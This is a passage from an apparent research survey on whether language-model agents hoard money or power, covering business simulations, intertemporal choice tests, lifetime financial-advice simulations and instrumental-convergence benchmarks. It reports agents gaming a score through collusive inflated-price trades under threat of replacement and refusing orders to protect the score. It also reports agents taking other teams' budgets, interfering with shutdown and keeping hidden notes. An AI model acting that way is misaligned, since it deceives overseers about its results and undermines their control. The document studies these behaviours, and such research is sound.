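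A survival instinct also fails to explain how the same models behaved when they had a task. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to collect a treasure that lay beyond a poisoned area, and warned them that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked another agent in half of the trials that had no task, entered the poisoned area in every trial. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which usually gave its energy away, followed the instruction in only a third of trials.

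Mohammadi and Yavari's prompt contains cues about how to act. Under the heading "Critical survival rule", they told agents that acting decisively on a reasonable plan is better than waiting for a perfect agreement. For agents that start with enough power, however, doing nothing is the best way to survive. They also tested adding a statement that agents feel guilty after using the forbidden grid and satisfied after giving or receiving power. Among agents that started with 30 units, this addition cut the amount taken by Gemini 2.0 Flash from 69 units to 14 and the amount taken by Qwen 2.5 72B from 57 to 9. Changing the starting stock from 30 units to 10 had a much smaller effect on both models.

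The wording didn't always have such a strong effect. When Qwen 2.5 72B agents started with 10 units, the same addition reduced the amount they took only from 81 to 55, still more than 20 times what they needed. Mohammadi and Yavari also found that the starting stock significantly changed how five of the 11 models used the grid, even though the instructions were the same.

The Energy Society gives the clearest evidence that agents respond to their circumstances as well as to the wording. The collective goal was the same whether or not larger models spent more energy per token, but agents donated energy only in the version where some of them ran out. They seem to have treated donations as a way to restart the others, but they misjudged whether the restarted agents would earn the energy back.

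## Do language-model agents running a business invest their cash or sit on it?

A company has to spend money before it can earn any, and the return may take months. Several research groups have built company simulations for language-model agents that include this delay, let investments compound, and end the run when the account is empty. Unlike some of the survival worlds, these simulations give the agent a clear objective, which can be used to judge whether it held too much cash.

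### When the closing balance is the score

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* summarises one of the simpler simulations, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, and researchers compare models by their final balance, averaged over five runs. CEO-Bench, a harder simulation from researchers at Princeton University, also scores models by final cash.

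With this kind of score, the agent never consumes anything. In the terms of the earlier savings model, reward is proportional to the stock, comes only at the last step and is not discounted. The best policy is to finish with as much money as possible, so an agent that closes with $12 million has done well at its task. The balance is not evidence of an instrumental drive, because instrumental convergence is about what agents seek as a means to other goals, and here money is the final goal. Similarly, if someone scored a chess program on the number of computers it rented, we couldn't infer from a high score whether chess programs tend to seek computers as a means of winning.

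A low closing balance doesn't show restraint either, since the agent may have spent the money badly. Cash that the agent left idle while it still had profitable uses for it is more informative. If spending a dollar now would bring in more than a dollar before the end, the agent should spend it, unless it needs the dollar as a reserve against bankruptcy. Idle cash beyond that reserve is hoarding by the task's objective.

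Suppose a company gains one customer for every $60 of advertising. Each customer brings in $10 a month, and 10% of customers leave after each payment. If n monthly payments remain, the expected income from a new customer is

10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

In a run with 16 monthly payments, $60 spent on advertising at the start returns about $81. The same spending returns $61 when nine payments remain and $57 when eight remain, so the company should advertise for the first eight months, then stop and let its cash build up. Saving the cash during the first eight months would have been hoarding, although the bank statement might look much the same.

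The end-of-run drawdown also takes a different form in such a task, because the company's customers and product quality are resources too, and they add nothing to the score after the last day. A good policy lets them run down as the deadline approaches and turns them into cash, so the cash balance should rise when an observer might expect it to fall.

### How spending pays back in CEO-Bench

The agent in CEO-Bench runs a fictional subscription software company. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*. The run lasts 500 days but ends early if the balance falls below zero. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with business clients, mostly by writing and running its own code.

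Money spent on growth comes back in stages:

1. Development spending improves the product, with diminishing returns. Spending $10,000 a day on improvements for one group of customers adds 58% more quality than spending $5,000. Larger research projects take longer and have uncertain results.
2. Advertising attracts potential customers, who subscribe if the product seems good enough for its price.
3. Subscribers pay every 30 days for as long as the product still satisfies them. They also refer other customers, and their satisfaction affects the company's reputation.

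This growth is limited because each of the 26 customer groups is finite. A competitor also keeps raising customers' expectations, partly by copying the company's improvements, so a given level of product quality loses value over time. A company that stops investing is therefore likely to lose its customers.

In CEO-Bench, costs come well before revenue. In the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the balance fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days and later rose to $12.6 million. Someone who judged that run after a month would have concluded that the agent was wasting its money. In Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, the same model's balance grew fairly steadily after some early ups and downs, reaching about $5,700 on average.

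### Three models above a million dollars

The researchers ran each of 16 models three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with.

| Policy | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs | Course of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 | Kept adjusting its plans and kept a fairly small customer base to the end |
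| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 | Grew quickly, then wound down to no customers by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 | Grew early, became passive and had no customers from midway through |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 | Survived but lost most of its cash |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 | Cut spending early and waited |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 3 | Went bankrupt on day 59 |
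| Fixed rule, without a language model | $15.76 million | – | Spent the same amount on growth every day |

Choosing the best of three runs favours risky policies. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190. If those count as zero, its average is about $3.8 million, still well above the starting balance, so an agent trying to maximise expected final cash could reasonably accept a high risk of bankruptcy. Taking that risk differs from the gambling of a nearly ruined agent, because the company had a million dollars to lose.

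The results are also unstable. In an earlier set reported by The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 reached $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million, and all three beat the fixed rule. In the revised results, no model beats the rule, and GPT-5.5's best completed run ends with $33,000. The rule's score is the same in both sets, so the simulated economy probably changed less than the agents' runs did.

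### What the agents did with their money

Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case of an agent that may have stopped investing too soon. It explored many strategies at first, then became more passive once it had a cash reserve. Its notes show that it shifted from growth to harvesting, or collecting revenue from existing customers while spending less to keep them. One of its scripts from day 231 records that all 10,613 customers in one category cancelled when their subscriptions came up for renewal.

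Opus 4.8 had no customers and much of the run remaining, so its cash was idle. This was hoarding only if another round of investment would have paid for itself in the time left. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 kept revising its strategy and ended with about five times as much cash, which makes that plausible. But Fable 5 already had customers to build on, whereas Opus 4.8 would have had to start again against a competitor that had been raising customers' expectations for months.

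GPT-5.6 Sol had a better reason to stop. It had no customers left by day 420, when 80 days remained, and a subscriber who joined then could have made only two or three monthly payments. The company had little to gain from recruiting unless new customers were very cheap to acquire.

Claude Fable 5 planned explicitly for the deadline. On day 469 it wrote a script that estimated how much cash it would have under several assumptions about cancellations. The script reduced weekly spending on operations from $35,000 to $7,000 over the remaining weeks. The company had $12.59 million then and finished with $12.63 million, so the last month added about 0.3%. Holding nearly all its cash was sensible by that stage, because most new investments would have paid back too late.

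Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to sitting on its cash, repeatedly deciding to spend less, wait and protect its money. Yet its best run ended with $70,620, a loss of 93% of the money it was trying to protect. A company has costs even when it isn't growing, and cutting back on the product can drive away customers whose payments would have covered those costs. How cautiously an agent spends is therefore a poor indicator of how much cash it will end up with.

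### Underinvestment or poor execution?

None of the weaker models finished with most of its starting million dollars, which suggests that refusing to invest was not the main reason they failed. Nine models survived their best run but ended it below the starting balance, and the most successful of these, Qwen 3.7 Max, had lost 63% of its cash. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million in the middle of its best completed run and lost nearly all of it by the end.

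The bankruptcies also suggest that spending too little was rarely the main problem. Grok 4.20 lasted an average of 36 days, so it lost about $28,000 a day. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each lasted about 137 days and lost about $7,300 a day after any revenue.

The successful fixed rule spent close to that amount on growth. It put $6,200 a day into product development, nearly all of it for one group of customers, and from day 20 it spent another $750 a day on advertising. Without revenue, this budget would have reduced $1 million to $100,000 in about 130 days, but the rule survived because its spending attracted paying customers.

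What the agents bought mattered as well as how much they spent. Claude Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into improvements for particular customer groups, which are harder for the competitor to copy than general improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 put in 51% and Grok 4.20 put in 11%. Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also put less of their advertising money into the most effective channel than random choice would have. All three were much worse than the two Claude models at predicting their own cash four weeks ahead.

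The rule's $15.76 million shows that a profitable policy was possible, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents. The researchers gave the rule the best advertising channel, which the agents had to discover. They also tried 24 versions of the rule on the same random seed they used for the models, and reported the best one.

The rule also doesn't show how much an agent should invest. It never increased its daily budget for development and advertising as it became richer, so most of its cash must have been idle by the end. The best version used the largest of the three budgets the researchers tried, and a larger one might have done better. But versions that expanded into a second customer group on day 30 did worse, so spending more didn't always help.

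The search also tested precautionary saving. The rule stopped optional spending whenever cash fell to a set floor, and raising the floor from $100,000 to $300,000 did not change the best version's result on that seed. An agent that didn't know the market could justify a larger reserve at first, but a reserve of several million dollars would be harder to justify while good investments remained.

The researchers roughly estimate the highest achievable final balance at $2.2 billion. The gap between this figure and the agents' results doesn't measure how much money the agents failed to invest. The estimate assumes that the company serves all 26 customer groups and keeps every customer through all 16 billing dates, and the researchers multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for delays and other difficulties. But their plan starts ten research projects on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million,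 when the company has only $1 million.

For most of the models, poor execution explains the losses better than a reluctance to invest. Underinvestment is a stronger explanation for Claude Opus 4.8 after it had built its cash cushion. Researchers could measure the effect of underinvestment by copying the simulation at that point, making the model spend more in the copy, and checking whether it finishes with more cash than in the original.

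When agents were told to maximise their cash over 50 days instead of 500, every model tested finished below its starting balance. Claude Fable 5's best 500-day run had lost more than a third of its cash by day 30, so a strategy that suits 500 days can lose a lot of money over 50. An agent with so little time should probably invest much less. The published balances don't show whether the agents cut their investment or failed to earn it back.

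The software around the model affected the results too. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted less often and earned less when they ran inside the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The researchers suspect the cause was the tools' instructions, which were written for software development. A model may therefore leave cash idle because of how often the software prompts it to act, as well as because it prefers to keep money.

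### A reserve for the next downturn

A company can also fail because it holds too little cash. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian et al., 2026) tests this with EnterpriseArena, a simulated consumer-lending company that starts with $15 million and runs for 132 months. Each month, the agent can close the books to get accurate accounts, request new capital, or do nothing. A request may fail, and if it succeeds, the money takes one to six months to arrive. The agent doesn't decide how to invest its cash, so the simulation mainly tests whether it builds a large enough reserve in time.

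Only 16% of the runs by 11 language models lasted the full 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened. Two experienced finance professionals also ran the company, and both survived.

| Who ran the company | Runs that survived | Capital raised | Peak cash | Final cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | $207.1 million | $181.2 million | $136.7 million |
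| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $92.4 million | $100.2 million | $65.3 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $61.9 million | $54.2 million | $16.7 million |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $73.0 million | $77.5 million | $23.9 million |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | $26.7 million | $52.1 million | $11.2 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $1.7 million | $38.9 million | −$2.6 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | None | $38.8 million | −$2.3 million |

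Llama-3.3-70B raised no capital, and although its cash peaked at $38.8 million, it ran out after an average of 38 months. The business had evidently been doing well enough that the danger was hard to see. GPT-5.4 examined the company at the start and then did nothing in 99% of months. Qwen3.5-397B kept making forecasts but didn't request capital until its cash was nearly gone, although the money could take half a year to arrive.

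The professionals built up cash in the first 20 months, while conditions were good. They requested capital in only 3.4% of months, but 75% of their requests succeeded, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B, the best of the models. The professionals' lowest balance averaged $14.3 million, just below the starting amount, compared with $9.6 million for Qwen3.5-9B.

The professionals held more cash than they turned out to need, but they had no reason under the scoring rules to hold less. A surviving company's score is five times its last year's revenue, plus cash, minus a small charge for using information tools. The formula doesn't subtract outstanding debt or the value of the new shareholders' stake. Cash made up about 90% of the professionals' average score of $152.2 million, so they would have scored well by raising money and never using it.

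The spread of the two professionals' results implies that one borrowed about $152 million and the other nothing. The score can't show whether either choice was good for the company's owners, who would normally expect a return on their investment. In this simulation, a model that raised too little failed the task, but one that ended with a huge balance might have been following the scoring rule, preparing for another downturn, or both.

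### Rivals and the cost of competing

In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), newer models run eight companies that compete in the same market for 500 days, each starting with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 in goods. A company's score is its final cash plus the liquidation value of its remaining goods, minus the value it started with. Production capacity, reputation and unfinished research add nothing to the final valuation, so a company should stop investing in them while it still has time to recover the cost.

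Of the eight models and one fixed rule that took turns in the market, only three made a profit on average. GPT-6 Astra gained about $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. Two-thirds of the 216 company results were losses, although only 16 companies went bankrupt. A company that had just preserved its initial value would have beaten the averages of the other six policies. Most agents again struggled because their spending didn't pay for itself.

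The two best models made similar profits while spending different amounts. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly reduced its inventory and unused capacity. GPT-5.6 Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and then downsized as demand weakened. How much an agent invested would therefore have been a poor guide to its success.

An agent's spending also affected its rivals. Yan and colleagues compared markets that included a given model with matching markets where the fixed rule replaced it. When GPT-5.6 Sol was in the market, Claude Sonnet 5 spent more on development and innovation in all three versions of the economy and scored $196,000 lower on average. When GPT-6 Astra was in the market, rivals lost some revenue but on average saved more by cutting their spending.

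The paper treats these responses as possible explanations, since its experiments didn't control the rivals' spending separately. The responses suggest that competition can push an agent to invest more than is profitable. If so, an agent's balance may be falling because of its rivals, and an agent that seems eager to spend in such a market might be more cautious without them.

### Scoring profit instead of cash

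*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) scores companies on net income, so buying goods doesn't immediately lower the score. Six agents run farms, coffee roasters and shops, and trade with each other for 90 days. The model under test runs one of the roasters, which starts with $7,000 in cash and a small inventory. Buying beans exchanges cash for inventory, and the cost reduces net income only when the roaster sells the coffee, lets it spoil or writes down its value at the end.

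The researchers included a roaster that did nothing but wait. It lost $2,806 in 90 days, so sitting on cash cost about $31 a day. All eight models did better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, each more than twice the starting cash. A rule-based roaster that traded actively earned $3,163, more than three of the models did.

As in CEO-Bench, how agents used their money mattered more than how much revenue they brought in. Claude Opus 5.5 had slightly more revenue than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but made only about a third as much profit. Sonnet 5.5 sold its coffee at higher prices and bargained its suppliers down to about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7.

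Sonnet 5.5's results with less reasoning look more like underuse of its resources. Its gross margin was 48% on the low reasoning setting and 52% on the highest, but on the low setting it sold less than half as much, even though profitable business was available. Only the reasoning setting had changed, so a stronger preference for holding cash is an unlikely explanation.

Roasters can also make a one-time purchase of extra capacity. The whole cost comes off net income immediately, and the investment is profitable only if the roaster buys early and can sell the additional coffee. An agent may therefore be right to decline the purchase near the end of the run, even if it has plenty of cash.

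In a separate 30-day experiment, Sugiura and colleagues showed how an accounting rule can make an agent keep a resource. They told the agents running both roasters to earn at least $8,000 in net income or be replaced, and removed the rule that reduced overvalued inventory to market prices at the end. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, each agent sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. Each recorded nearly $12,000 in profit from its sale and kept the kilogram it had bought on its books at the full price.

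To protect its score, one roaster then turned down orders from both shops and kept beans it could have roasted and sold. Roasting more coffee would have used up the $12,000 kilogram first, and its price would have become an expense.

Agents traded at inflated prices in all three runs without the revaluation rule and in one of the three with it. With the rule in place, the two agents tried to influence the market price used to value their stock. They stopped selling their more expensive coffee to shops before the end of the run and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule would accept.

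## How patient are language models when they make or advise on saving decisions?

In the business simulations, the scoring rule determined how long an agent should hold its cash. People who ask a chatbot how much to save rarely give it such a rule, so its answer depends partly on how it weighs the present against the future. To measure this, researchers have offered models a choice between money now and more money later, and have fitted a discount factor to the models' financial advice.

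A fitted discount factor is the value that makes a consistent agent's choices match the model's most closely. It is different from the γ that the model's developers chose for training and from any deadline in the prompt. The model may not use such a number in its calculations, and other questions may produce a different value.

### Money now or money later

*EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests, includes a choice between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The prompt told 16 models that they were choosing for a user. The annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates correspond to discount factors of about 0.96 and 0.9 a year.

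Most models chose fairly consistently, and giving the user one of 36 different names made almost no difference. When the prompt specified the user's own interest rate, the models applied it correctly at least 94% of the time.

But choices between sums of money depend on available returns as well as patience. If a savings account pays 4%, even a very patient user should take $100 now over $103 in a year, because the $100 would grow to $104. The choices may therefore reflect the model's estimate of the growth factor A more than any discount factor. Fourteen of the 16 rates are between 3.8% and 7.5%, which is about what people might expect to earn on savings and investments.

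Studies disagree about whether models' choices follow a regular pattern. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums delayed by up to five years, and its choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve. The main analysis left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models, including several reasoning models, didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose relative to the delay.

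In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a psychology questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. They used the answers to estimate k in the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt), which gives the present value of $1 received in t days. The estimate was 0.0025 for the small model Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for each of Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. At these values, $100 in 30 days is worth $93 to $95 now to the models and $72 to the people.

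By this measure the models are far more patient than people. Yet even a k of 0.0016 means a model would need 29% more money to wait 180 days, while the highest interest rate in *EconEvals* implies about 6% more for the same wait. The two tests covered different models, but a gap this large suggests that the test method also affects the results.

A change of method also reversed the result for a single model. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later payment to find the amount at which Qwen3-4B switched options, the median k was 0.018, less patient than the human group. When they asked it to reason first, it often chose the immediate payment even when the later one was 20 times as large. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and in one earlier step it gave inflation as a reason. Sometimes it reasoned in favor of taking the money today but chose to wait in its final answer.

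### Deadlines and the order of the options

The same researchers gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts included a deadline. When it was one, two or five years away, only the six-month payment would arrive in time, and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose it in 95% to 100% of cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year payment about half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first.

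Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a simple rule of taking the early payment whenever the deadline is less than ten years away. But a model that worked out which payments would arrive in time would make the same choices, so this result doesn't show which method the models used.

Without a deadline, the order of the options mattered for some leading models too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment in 94% of cases when it came second and 17% when it came first, so its average of 55% mostly reflects the order rather than moderate patience. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order. It always waited for $300,000 or $500,000, but waited for $100,000 in only 62.5% of cases. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 in ten years requires growth of more than 18% a year, so an agent with any of the interest rates in *EconEvals* would always have waited.

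Prompts can also steer how patient a model's choices are. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when given future-oriented prompts.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents time horizons in its middle and upper layers, in order from seconds to centuries. Adding a suitable vector to the activations in one of these layers made a long-term answer about 3.4 times as likely relative to a short-term one. This is some evidence that the model's internal representations of time can affect its choices, but it doesn't apply one discount factor consistently in its answers.

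### Waiting for a second marshmallow

An agent with saved resources has to decide repeatedly whether to keep waiting or spend them. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested this kind of decision with a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take 1 point and stop, or continue towards a reward of 2 points at the end.

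At the start, waiting is better if 2γ²⁰ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.966. With five steps left, γ above 0.87 is enough. An agent with a fixed γ that waits at the first step should therefore wait at every later step, because the larger reward keeps getting closer. The same is true of a hyperbolic discounter.

In 84,540 runs with eight models, agents took the early point about one time in six. Roughly three-fifths of those agents had already waited at least once, so a fixed pattern of discounting can't explain their choices. Some of those choices could come from a small chance of a random slip at each step.

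Much of the impatience came from the roles in the prompts. At any given step, the odds that an agent took the point were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one, and 5.6 times as high for an elderly one. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), a companion study of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, found that agents took the point early in 24% of runs. When the prompt specified neither age nor craving for sweets, almost all of them waited to the end. Requiring agents to question themselves before each choice made them less likely to wait.

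### A lifetime of financial advice

These tests use one-off payments, whereas saving involves a stock that changes over many years. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated what would happen to people who followed a language model's advice throughout their adult lives. They first asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22, repeating the same steps every year:

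1. The simulation picks prompts by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 gives advice in up to 200 words, with no memory of earlier years.
3. A smaller model converts the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulation draws changes in pay and employment and the returns on investments, which determine the person's position the next year.

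In one example, a 26-year-old had an after-tax income of $62,223 and savings of $24,380. The advice amounted to spending $44,378 and saving another $17,845.

The researchers compared the results with a life-cycle model, in which people maximise their discounted enjoyment of spending over an uncertain lifetime of at most 90 years. They searched for the discount factor and risk aversion that best matched the model to people following the advice. They compared wealth relative to income during working life and the share of wealth in stocks at each age. Risk aversion here is η from the earlier savings model, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls.

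| Model giving the advice | Prompts | Fitted discount factor per year | Fitted risk aversion | Weight on enjoyment 40 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Written by respondents | 1.034 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Written by respondents | 1.032 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written by respondents | 1.054 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Structured, written by the researchers | 0.990 | 4.7 | 0.67 |

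The risk aversion is within the usual range, but a discount factor above 1 means enjoyment counts for more the later it comes. GPT-5.2's advice would make sense for a 25-year-old only if they valued enjoyment at 65 almost four times as much as enjoyment now.

The fitted value fell to 0.99 with a structured prompt that listed all the person's financial details and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. This prompt also assumed that the person was single and had no dependents, which may have removed a reason to save. The same model can therefore seem extremely patient or fairly ordinary, depending on the prompt.

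### Rules of thumb and unused reserves

GPT-5.2's advice often followed simple rules. During working life, 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the amounts were multiples of $5,000. In retirement, over 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% of the person's assets or less, although people typically retired with more than $1 million. Almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdrew so little.

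The advice also made little use of savings. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income and the spending GPT-5.2 recommended both fell by about half, even though they had substantial savings. In the life-cycle model, people drew on their savings and barely cut their spending.

By that model's standard, this is hoarding, because wealth left at death brings no reward and a reserve for unemployment does little good if its owner hardly touches it when unemployed. The failure to spend down savings is clearest near the end of life. An 85-year-old who withdraws 4% a year will still have more than 80% of the money at 90, even if it earns nothing. By contrast, the earlier agent with γ = 0.99 and a logarithmic reward spent 20% of its remaining stock in a single step when it had five steps left.

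Extreme patience doesn't explain these choices either. The people in the fitted life-cycle model had a discount factor of 1.034 and still withdrew more than 4%. With a risk aversion of 5.3, halving someone's spending makes the next dollar about 39 times as valuable to them, so they have a strong reason to use their savings after losing a job. The discount factor that reproduces the advice for working life therefore doesn't reproduce the advice for retirement.

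More likely, GPT-5.2 repeats advice it learned from human writing. Financial advisers commonly recommend withdrawing 4% a year in retirement, and real households also cut their spending sharply after a job loss. Missing information seems to matter less. When Choukhmane and colleagues added all the person's financial details to the respondents' prompts, 92% of withdrawals were still 4% or less, and the drop in spending after job loss was nearly the same.

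The extra saving could also be a reasonable hedge. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the language model may recommend a high target because people usually save less than they are told to. Retirees may want to leave money to their children, though few respondents mentioned this. They may also live past 90, which nobody in the life-cycle model does. The advice would also help many people who have saved too little. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000, while nearly everyone who followed the advice had more than that by age 30. These reasons support building up savings more than they support leaving them untouched after a job loss.

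Errors in economic reasoning are another possible cause. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 older models on multiple-choice problems in microeconomics, which it takes to include decisions about consumption over time. OpenAI's o1-preview performed best on every kind of problem, but most other large models did poorly on at least a few. Models sometimes solved a simpler problem than the one asked, or worked backwards from the answer options. A round-number saving rule might be a similar shortcut. But GPT-5.2 relied less on such rules when given the structured prompt, so inability can't be the whole explanation.

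### Do patient answers predict patient behaviour?

*EconEvals* leaves open how far its interest rates apply in other settings. None of these studies compares a model's answers with how it manages a stock of its own. The earlier simulations allow a rough comparison, because some used the same models.

When Rios-Sialer and colleagues' prompts set no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. Both models also mostly waited when they ran companies in the earlier simulations, and both did badly. A model can get the larger sum on a questionnaire just by waiting, but a company has to spend money or raise capital first, so a model willing to wait may still fail to do what would make waiting worthwhile.

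OpenAI's o4-mini had one of the lowest implied interest rates in *EconEvals*, at 3.9%, a sign of patience. In the 13-turn survival simulation, its agents took far more power than they needed. Patience would not explain the excess, because even a perfectly patient agent has no use for power left over after the last turn.

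## Do existing tests of instrumental convergence measure hoarding, and what would?

Few of the experiments described so far set out to test instrumental convergence. Those that do mostly record whether an agent breaks a rule to get something useful. To detect hoarding, a test would also have to measure how much the agent keeps and for how long, then compare that with what the best policy would keep.

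### Taking a resource to finish a job

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests ten language models on seven simulated workplace tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine is switched off. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that usually breaks the rules. Depending on the task, the shortcut is to use resources meant for someone else, interfere with a shutdown or keep hidden notes for later sessions. A program checks the state of the simulated computer to see whether the agent took the shortcut.

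The researchers ran eight variants of each task three times with each model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The rate was 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no more than 6.5% for any other model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

The *Instrumental Choices* website gives the number of cases in each task. If the tasks are grouped by what the shortcut would gain, there are as many cases of gaining resources as of avoiding a shutdown or stoppage.

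| What the shortcut gains | Tasks | Runs | Shortcuts taken | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as budget or computing quota | 3 | 720 | 42 | 5.8% |
| Continued operation despite a shutdown or stoppage | 3 | 720 | 42 | 5.8% |
| Memory that lasts between sessions | 1 | 240 | 2 | 0.8% |

The budget task accounts for 37 of the 42 resource cases, and Gemini 3 Flash alone took the budget shortcut in 17 of its 24 runs. The shutdown figure may be slightly too high, because a later audit found no sign of a shortcut in three of the 42 cases, including the only two attributed to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

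The variants help explain why agents took the shortcuts. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37. In two other variants, the rules allowed the shortcut, and agents took it in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in only one when it was useless. This is some evidence that agents took shortcuts to finish the task and not to gain resources for their own sake, although only three of the seven tasks involved resources. Because the rules allowed the shortcut in those two variants, 18 of the 86 cases broke no rule.

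In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the researchers gave agents an approved way to report that they were blocked. Agents with this option took the shortcut in 4 of 18 runs, compared with 13 of 18 for agents without it. A reminder of the rules had the same effect.

None of these figures measures hoarding. In one run of the budget task, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team. It broke a rule but took no more than the task required. The scoring program checks whether an unauthorised transfer succeeded, so an agent that took ten times as much would have received the same label. The task also ends too soon to show whether an agent would return credits it didn't use.

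A modified version could measure hoarding. The researchers could put 5,000 credits within the agent's reach, continue the simulation for several weeks, and record how many credits the agent took, used and gave back.

### Asking models how they would behave

An earlier test, InstrumentalEval, comes from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) by He, Li and colleagues. It gives a model 76 written scenarios, and a second language model judges whether each answer shows instrumental convergence. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) lists the test's six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. None of them is about acquiring or keeping resources.

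Some of the scenarios also invite the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one, a model is helping to organise a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The model is asked for its plans, including "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that describes a secret plan may just be answering the question.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a test finds instrumental convergence. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) added a short instruction to the end of each scenario. The judge found instrumental convergence in 81.7% of Qwen3-30B Instruct's answers when the instruction encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and in 2.8% when it told the model to be transparent and accept being overridden. These figures show how closely the model follows instructions,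 but they don't show what it would do without any.

Alparslan and colleagues ran the same 76 scenarios at 16 stages in the training of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8% by the end. A larger model in the same family also finished below its starting rate.

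The decline is fairly well supported, but the peak is not. Two models judged the answers from the stage with the highest rate and agreed on only 55% of them, barely better than chance. If one judge labels 46% of the answers positive, a second judge labeling at random would agree with it on 46% to 54% of them, depending on how many it labels positive.

This emphasis on control is common. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, observes that experiments often measure power-seeking by whether a model evades human control or uses illegitimate means to win. A model could do either without accumulating anything. It could also accumulate far more than it needs while obeying every instruction, as GPT-5.2's financial advice suggests.

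### Why early spending is hard to interpret

Even a test that recorded an agent's stock at every step could be misleading. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that slower growth in a reward produces the same behaviour as stronger discounting. This is an identification problem, meaning the data fit both explanations equally well.

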